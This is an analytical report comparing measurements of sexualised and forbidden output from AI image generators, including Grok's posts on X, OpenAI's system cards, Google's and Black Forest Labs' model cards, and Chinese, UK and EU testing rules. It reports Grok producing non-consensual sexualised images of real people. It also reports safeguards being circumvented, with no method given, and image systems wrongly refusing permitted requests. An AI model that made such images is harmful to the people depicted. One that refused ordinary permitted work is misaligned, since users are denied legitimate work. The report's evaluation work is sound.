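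The two totals for all pictures are consistent. The centre counted 4.6 million over eleven days, only slightly more than the newspaper counted over nine, but Grok was posting far fewer pictures before 31 December. The centre and the newspaper therefore disagree mostly about which pictures to call sexualised.

The newspaper counted only women, which explains part of the gap between 65% and 41%. If women made up 81% of the people in the centre's sexualised pictures, as they did in Bouchaud's pictures of people in minimal attire, the centre's figure for women alone would be about 53%.

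That leaves about 12 points to explain. The centre counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids. The newspaper presumably used OpenAI's moderation tool to look for sexual content, since its article links to the tool. That tool missed most of the sexual images in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test, and it probably missed many mild cases here too. Conger and colleagues call their own figure conservative.

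The choice of dates affects the totals more than the shares. Grok posted 311,762 pictures in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and about fourteen times as many in the next nine days. At the earlier rate, if 53% of the pictures showed people in minimal attire, Grok would have posted about 18,000 such pictures a day. The centre's estimate works out at about 273,000 sexualised pictures a day.

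Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" pictures an hour over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The newspaper's estimate comes to about 8,300 an hour and the centre's to 11,400. The three figures are reasonably close, given that the last two are averages over longer periods and use different definitions.

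None of these totals measures how many pictures were made without consent. Engadget points out that the centre didn't look at the prompts, so its three million include scenes generated from text alone and pictures that users made of themselves. heise online's *Analyses* calls the pictures "sexualized deepfakes", which goes further than the evidence allows. The number of deepfakes must be large, given how many people used Grok to edit other people's photographs, but the centre's data can't show how large.

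A share also means little if the researchers searched for abusive requests. *Grok'd*, from the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), analysed 1,625 requests from a single hour on 7 January. It found that 98% of the requests about women were sexualised, compared with 66% of those about men. But CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, because X's developer interface restricted what CIR could collect. The 98% therefore applies only to requests that matched the search and can't be compared with the 53% or 65%.

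CIR's data are more useful for judging prompt filters. More than half of the requests contained similar or repeated wording with no apparent purpose except to undress or degrade someone. A filter for those phrases could have blocked many of them with little effect on other users. It might not have worked for long, since CIR's analysts took 15 minutes on 9 January to find two ways around the safeguards then in place.

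### Before and after X's restrictions

On 9 January (8 January in the New York Times account), X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reports that the measures applied to paying subscribers too.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's pictures on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The drop is too large to be sampling error unless the samples were very small. AI Forensics takes it as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards.

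The timing makes it harder to tell which measure caused the fall. AI Forensics took its second sample on or before the day of the 14 January announcement, so the new measures could have caused the fall only if X had switched some of them on early. The subscription rule had already changed who could request pictures. Verified users, who pay for their accounts, made 22% of the pictures before the rule and virtually all of them afterwards.

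A simple calculation shows what it would take for the subscription rule to explain the fall alone. Let v be the share of verified users' pictures that showed minimal attire before the change, and u the share for everyone else:

0.53 = 0.22 × v + 0.78 × u

If verified users had always been at 10%, the others must have been at about 65%. Such a large difference between two groups using the same tool seems unlikely, so filters probably caused much of the drop. But AI Forensics published no separate rates for the two groups, and some users may have lost interest or been put off by the outcry.

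A safeguard against one kind of clothing can also lead to images of similar clothing instead. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The Center for Countering Digital Hate would count the bathing suits as sexualised because its definition includes all swimwear, but a classifier that detected only underwear and bikinis would record an improvement.

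The change on X didn't extend to Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it far more explicit than anything in the samples from X. The brief doesn't explain how AI Forensics chose the conversations, so the finding can't be used as a failure rate for the app. But Grok could clearly still produce such material after the account on X had become stricter.

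X also said in January that it would block pictures of real people in revealing clothing only in places where they are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the app. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that users in the United States could still make such pictures in the app afterwards. Reuters' reporters also got Grok to sexualise photographs in private after the restrictions. If some users moved from X to the app, the fall on X overstates the fall in Grok's total output, but public posts can't show whether they did.

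### Five weeks of posts after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, from 19 February to 27 March 2026. X had refused their request for research access, so they used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times each day. They collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated a picture in 51,477 of them, and the pictures were still available for 50,041 of those.

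Their definition was much narrower than those used in January. A conversation counted only if a user had explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok had made it. Qwen3.5, an open-weight vision-language model, flagged 2,643 conversations. One annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, which was 3.05% of all the conversations examined. Without the human check, the rate would have been 5.3%.

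The researchers roughly assessed consent from the wording of the requests. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding these cases lowers the rate to 2.94%. Wording is only a proxy for consent, because a user can pretend to be the person shown or can have that person's permission.

The 3% is probably too low, because Qwen3.5 missed some cases. Fontana and colleagues estimated its recall at about 98%, using 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had not, which corresponds to one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. The full set had about 47,400 unflagged conversations, so a 1% miss rate would mean around 470 missed cases and a true rate of about 4%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single case, and the real number of missed cases could be close to zero or over 2,000.

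Missing pictures make the rate more uncertain. The researchers couldn't analyse 1,436 conversations. X or its users had probably deleted many of the pictures in them, and abusive pictures may be more likely to be deleted. If all 1,436 had been cases, the rate would be 5.8%.

The January counts included any picture of someone in a bikini, whatever the user had asked for, so these figures don't show that abuse fell from 53% or 65% to 3%. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate had risen or fallen.

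The confirmed cases do show that the restrictions did not always work. X had said that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, yet 60.4% of the confirmed cases involved requests to make someone's clothing more revealing. New cases appeared throughout the five weeks. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Qwen3.5 classified 23% as private individuals, but this figure is very rough because the model assigned the right public role in only 52% of the cases that people checked.

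The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had suspended each user after their first confirmed case, and none had returned under another account, 687 cases (45%) would not have happened. CIR had argued in January that limiting Grok to subscribers would at least make offenders easier to trace and ban, because X would have their payment details.

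## Tests by developers and tests required by law

Outside researchers could count the pictures that Grok posted on X, but not the requests it refused. Developers have both figures and can also test the model with their filters switched off. Some publish the results in a system card or model card, a document released with the model.

### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI tested the March 2025 release of 4o image generation with prompts from three sources. It hired outside specialists to try to make the system break its rules, a practice called red teaming, and turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It also generated thousands of artificial conversations from its written policies. The third source was text prompts meant to resemble real use. OpenAI reports scores for avoiding mistakes, which this table converts into error rates.

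| Prompts | Forbidden output, filters only | Forbidden output, with chat model's refusals | Permitted requests refused, filters only | Permitted requests refused, with chat model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Artificial conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Resembling real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The system refused 14.4% of the testers' permitted requests but only 0.7% of the realistic ones, presumably because the testers' requests were close to the limits of the rules. An ordinary user would therefore have had far fewer permitted requests refused than the first two rows suggest.

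The realistic prompts also produced the most forbidden output, which is odd because nobody designed them as attacks. OpenAI doesn't explain this or say how many there were. It chose the prompts from across its safety categories, so 6.8% is probably not the share of all everyday requests that produced forbidden output.

The chat model's refusals blocked more acceptable requests on some subjects than on others. On 1,266 examples from the testers about violence, abuse and hate, they cut forbidden output from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. On 364 examples about erotic content, they cut forbidden output from 2.9% to 2.1% and raised wrongful refusals from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI's rules allow violence in fiction and hateful symbols in educational or critical settings, so the system has to judge the context as well as the subject, and it evidently did this badly.

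The system scored 0.999 on 25 examples from the testers in the category of instructions for illegal activities. This can't be a simple pass rate, because one failure would give 0.96 and no failures would give 1. OpenAI may have averaged repeated runs or graded scores, but the card doesn't describe either.

The addendum has no separate score for restricted symbols or public figures. OpenAI had stopped trying to block all images of public figures, so a picture of a recognisable adult politician no longer counted as a failure in itself.

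OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0 gives more detail about the grading. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then counted how many of the forbidden pictures the filters would have caught. The filters cut the failure rate from 22.0% to 0.9%.

This method measures recall well but leaves out false positives. The grader found nothing wrong with 2,427 of the 3,112 pictures, and the card doesn't show how many of these the filters would have blocked.

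The grader's mistakes also matter more at low failure rates. Suppose it recognised only 90% of the forbidden pictures, and the filters missed all of the other 10%. There would then have been about 76 failures on top of the 27 reported, and the final failure rate would be 3.3% instead of 0.9%. This assumption is pessimistic, but a grader and a filter that follow the same company policy could easily miss the same pictures.

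The card for Images 2.5, from September 2026, compares two new models with Images 2.0 on the same prompts. With all safeguards on, the main model had a failure rate of 1.09%, the other new model 1.41%, and Images 2.0 1.64%. The rate for Images 2.0 is almost twice the one in its own card, perhaps because the prompts or the grading had changed. Both new models had lower failure rates than Images 2.0 in this direct comparison, although comparing only the headline figures from the two cards would make Images 2.5 look slightly worse.

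The results for extremism, the category closest to extremist insignia, are much less certain than they look. Both new models had a failure rate of 0.00%, compared with 2.56% for Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, where a single failure would be 2.56%. A model with no failures in 39 attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 7% on such prompts.

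OpenAI warns that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes. But the company groups compromising pictures of real people in an "other" category with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards, among other things. The main model's failure rate for the whole category was 1.64%, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for real people.

Neither 2026 card reports how often the system refuses permitted requests, a figure OpenAI published in 2025. The newer tests couldn't measure it because all their prompts were designed to break the rules. OpenAI's index of its cards, *Deployment safety*, also lists a card for Images 2.6, so the figures for Images 2.5 aren't OpenAI's latest.

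### Google, Black Forest Labs and xAI

Google's model cards for its Nano Banana image models include many measurements of quality but don't report how often the safeguards fail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, gives scores from human comparisons with other models on sixteen kinds of task, including charts and doodles, each with a margin of error.

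To test safety, Google ran automated and human evaluations during training, had specialists attack the model, and used evaluators from outside the development team. The card lists these kinds of test but doesn't give the number of prompts, the share that produced forbidden pictures, or the share of harmless requests refused. The safety sections of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) are almost identical and omit the same figures.

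All three cards refer readers to the cards for the language models on which Google built the image models, but these are of limited help because their tests score written answers, not generated pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the model met the company's launch thresholds for child safety and that its content safety performance was similar to or better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has a table of changes from the previous model, such as 0.10% for text safety and 0.33% for answers about images. The table gives only the changes, so 0.10% could be a change from 1% or from 20%.

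*A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation of seven leading models, gives Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on T2ISafety, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Both models did badly on violent and disturbing content. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter a prompt and draw something milder, while Seedream either blocked the request or let a harmful picture through.

Google may also be refusing legitimate requests. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone in the lingerie and sleepwear industry complains that the safety filter keeps blocking ordinary product pictures. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but Google could show it by publishing its own counts.

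Black Forest Labs had outside evaluators test whether its open-weight model FLUX.2 [dev] would produce sexual images of children or of people who hadn't consented. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the evaluators tried text alone, text with one uploaded image, and text with several. The company retrained the model in response and commissioned a final test of about 2,800 prompts that also compared the model with other open-weight models.

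Black Forest Labs describes the final version as highly resilient and more resilient than leading open alternatives. In a separate announcement, it reports more than ten times fewer vulnerabilities for the FLUX.2 family in third-party tests. Neither statement is enough to calculate a failure rate, since a tenfold difference could mean 5% instead of 50% or 0.1% instead of 1%.

xAI's relevant document, *Reporting non-consensual intimate content*, explains how to report a picture made with Grok. The person depicted has to find the picture first, and by then the safeguards have already failed.

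### China's question banks and pass rates

China has set minimum numbers for these tests, while developers elsewhere mostly choose what to measure and publish. In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a document of basic security requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public, including services that make images. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but the tests matter in practice because many public services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

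TC260-003 lists 31 risks. They include the promotion of violence or pornography, extremism, several kinds of discrimination, and violations of a person's rights over their own image. The provider has to build three banks of test questions and draw samples from them:

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs free of the listed risks |
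| Questions the service should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The provider must check the generated content by human review, by keywords and by a classifier, with at least 1,000 questions and a 90% pass rate for each method. Keyword checks suit text and only work on a picture if it contains writing.

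Because of the last row, a provider can't pass the Chinese test by refusing everything, which makes the test more complete than OpenAI's 2026 cards. But the result depends heavily on which harmless questions the provider chooses. For example, if the chat model's refusals are counted, 4o image generation would fail a 5% limit on the outside testers' permitted requests but easily pass on the realistic ones.

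A model can also get a high overall score while failing completely on one kind of content. The main bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks involving political and social values or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, and the provider decides how to spread the remaining 870 questions.

Violence and pornography share one category, so together they could have as few as 50 of the 2,000 questions, and image rights could have as few as 20. A random sample of 1,000 would then include about 35 questions from these two categories. A service that failed all of them but passed everything else would still score about 96%, well above the required 90%.

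The refusal test has the same weakness. The bank of forbidden questions must include at least 20 on each of the 17 risks, so violence and pornography could make up just 4% of it. A service that refused none of these questions could still score 96% by refusing all the others. To prevent this, a regulator would need to set a separate pass rate for each category.

Because providers write their own questions, two providers with the same score may have taken very different tests. The standard gives a regulator a minimum to enforce, but it doesn't rank image generators.

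### Pictures that testers may not make

Testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children can be a crime if the tester uses the usual method of sending a prompt and examining the picture, because a successful test would create an illegal image. In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 prohibits making an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, a term that covers realistic computer-generated images.

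Developers can lawfully test some of the parts separately. They can check whether a model draws adult nudity and, in a different test, whether it draws ordinary images of clothed children. A model that can do both may also be able to combine them, so removing either ability lowers the risk. Developers can also send forbidden prompts to the prompt filter with the image model disconnected, which tests the filter but not what the model would have drawn.

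OpenAI tested a classifier for 4o image generation that detects realistic children in uploaded photographs. OpenAI's rules at launch prohibited any editing of these photographs. The classifier missed about 33 of 1,113 pictures of children, a recall of 97%. About a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else, presumably often young-looking adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

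OpenAI also says it red-teamed the system for child safety in line with recommendations from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. The addendum gives no failure rate for these tests.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that developers find known abuse images by comparing files with lists of digital fingerprints, or hashes, and use classifiers to find unknown ones. A newly generated image won't be on any list, so only a classifier could catch it. But measuring the classifier's recall requires real examples, which most researchers are not allowed to possess.

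In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would create a legal exception for testing whether AI models can produce abuse images. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. The government also wanted the exception to cover tests of safeguards against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Only authorised testers could rely on it, so journalists and most academics would still have to use indirect methods.

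The United States had no equivalent scheme when the UK announced its plan. Federal law prohibits computer-generated sexual images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, as well as pictures altered to show an identifiable child. It gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. That defence may protect someone who comes across an image by accident, but testers cannot rely on it to run thousands of prompts.

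### European duties to assess risk

European Union law requires risk assessments but does not set pass rates like China's. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. In January 2026, after Grok produced a large number of sexualised pictures, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had met this duty. The law lets each platform decide how many prompts to test.

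The EU's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing a systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial tests. This class covers the most powerful models and may not include a specialised image generator.

The AI Act's transparency rules apply to more developers but concern a different stage. Black Forest Labs (2026) used the EU's template to summarise the training data for FLUX 3, which includes more than a billion images. The company describes the image datasets as "safety-filtered". Readers can infer from this that it removed some material, but not how often the finished model produces forbidden images.

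The EU's ban on tools that undress people gives testers a clearer target, since a sexualised picture of a real person who hasn't consented is a failure however harmless the prompt looks. The ban is easy to apply to an app sold for undressing people, but for a general image generator that usually refuses, a regulator would still have to decide what failure rate is too high.

### Developers' results and outside results

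A developer can find out why a safeguard failed. OpenAI knows whether the prompt filter, the image filter or both failed to stop a picture, whereas an outsider often sees only an error message. A developer can also test a model and fix problems before the public uses it.

Developers can also test on a larger scale. OpenAI made ten judgements on each of 3,112 pictures, more than 31,000 in total, which is far more than a small research team could make by hand. For *Safety Evaluation of Google’s Gemini Nano Banana Image Model*, two people reviewed 21 pictures from 24 attempts. They often found unsafe content, but with so few attempts, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The study is more useful as evidence that particular tactics can work, such as approaching a forbidden request over several turns.

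Using many prompts doesn't make up for using a narrow range of them. When OpenAI compared Images 2.5 with its predecessor, Images 2.0, the older model had a failure rate of 0.36% on hate prompts. When Chu and colleagues asked the same generation of model, GPT Image 2, to draw hateful scenes with animals in place of people, the failure rate was 66.6%. The safeguards may have differed between the access routes used in the two tests, and Chu and colleagues tested only one kind of hateful image. Even so, OpenAI's low failure rate is evidently a poor guide to how the model handles kinds of requests that OpenAI's test may not have included.

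The political results differ just as much, at 0.35% in OpenAI's test of the main Images 2.5 model and 80% in NewsGuard's test of OpenAI's new generator. NewsGuard may have tested a later version. The measures also differ, because OpenAI counts violations of its own policy, which allows many pictures of politicians, whereas NewsGuard counted pictures that supported a falsehood.

Developers also choose the grader and decide which results to publish. They benefit commercially from a low failure rate. Repeated work on one set of prompts can improve the score without making the system much safer on other requests. OpenAI acknowledges that its Images 2.5 results apply to a fixed set of prompts and that the automated labels may contain errors.

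The companies' own figures are most useful for comparing versions of one product on the same prompts, as OpenAI did with Images 2.0 and 2.5. They are a poor basis for choosing between companies, because no two companies covered here published results on a shared test. Outside testers can give every product the same prompts and use the same definition of failure, and they would learn more if developers let them switch the filters on and off. Developers' own results would be more credible if someone else chose the prompts and kept them secret until the test was over.
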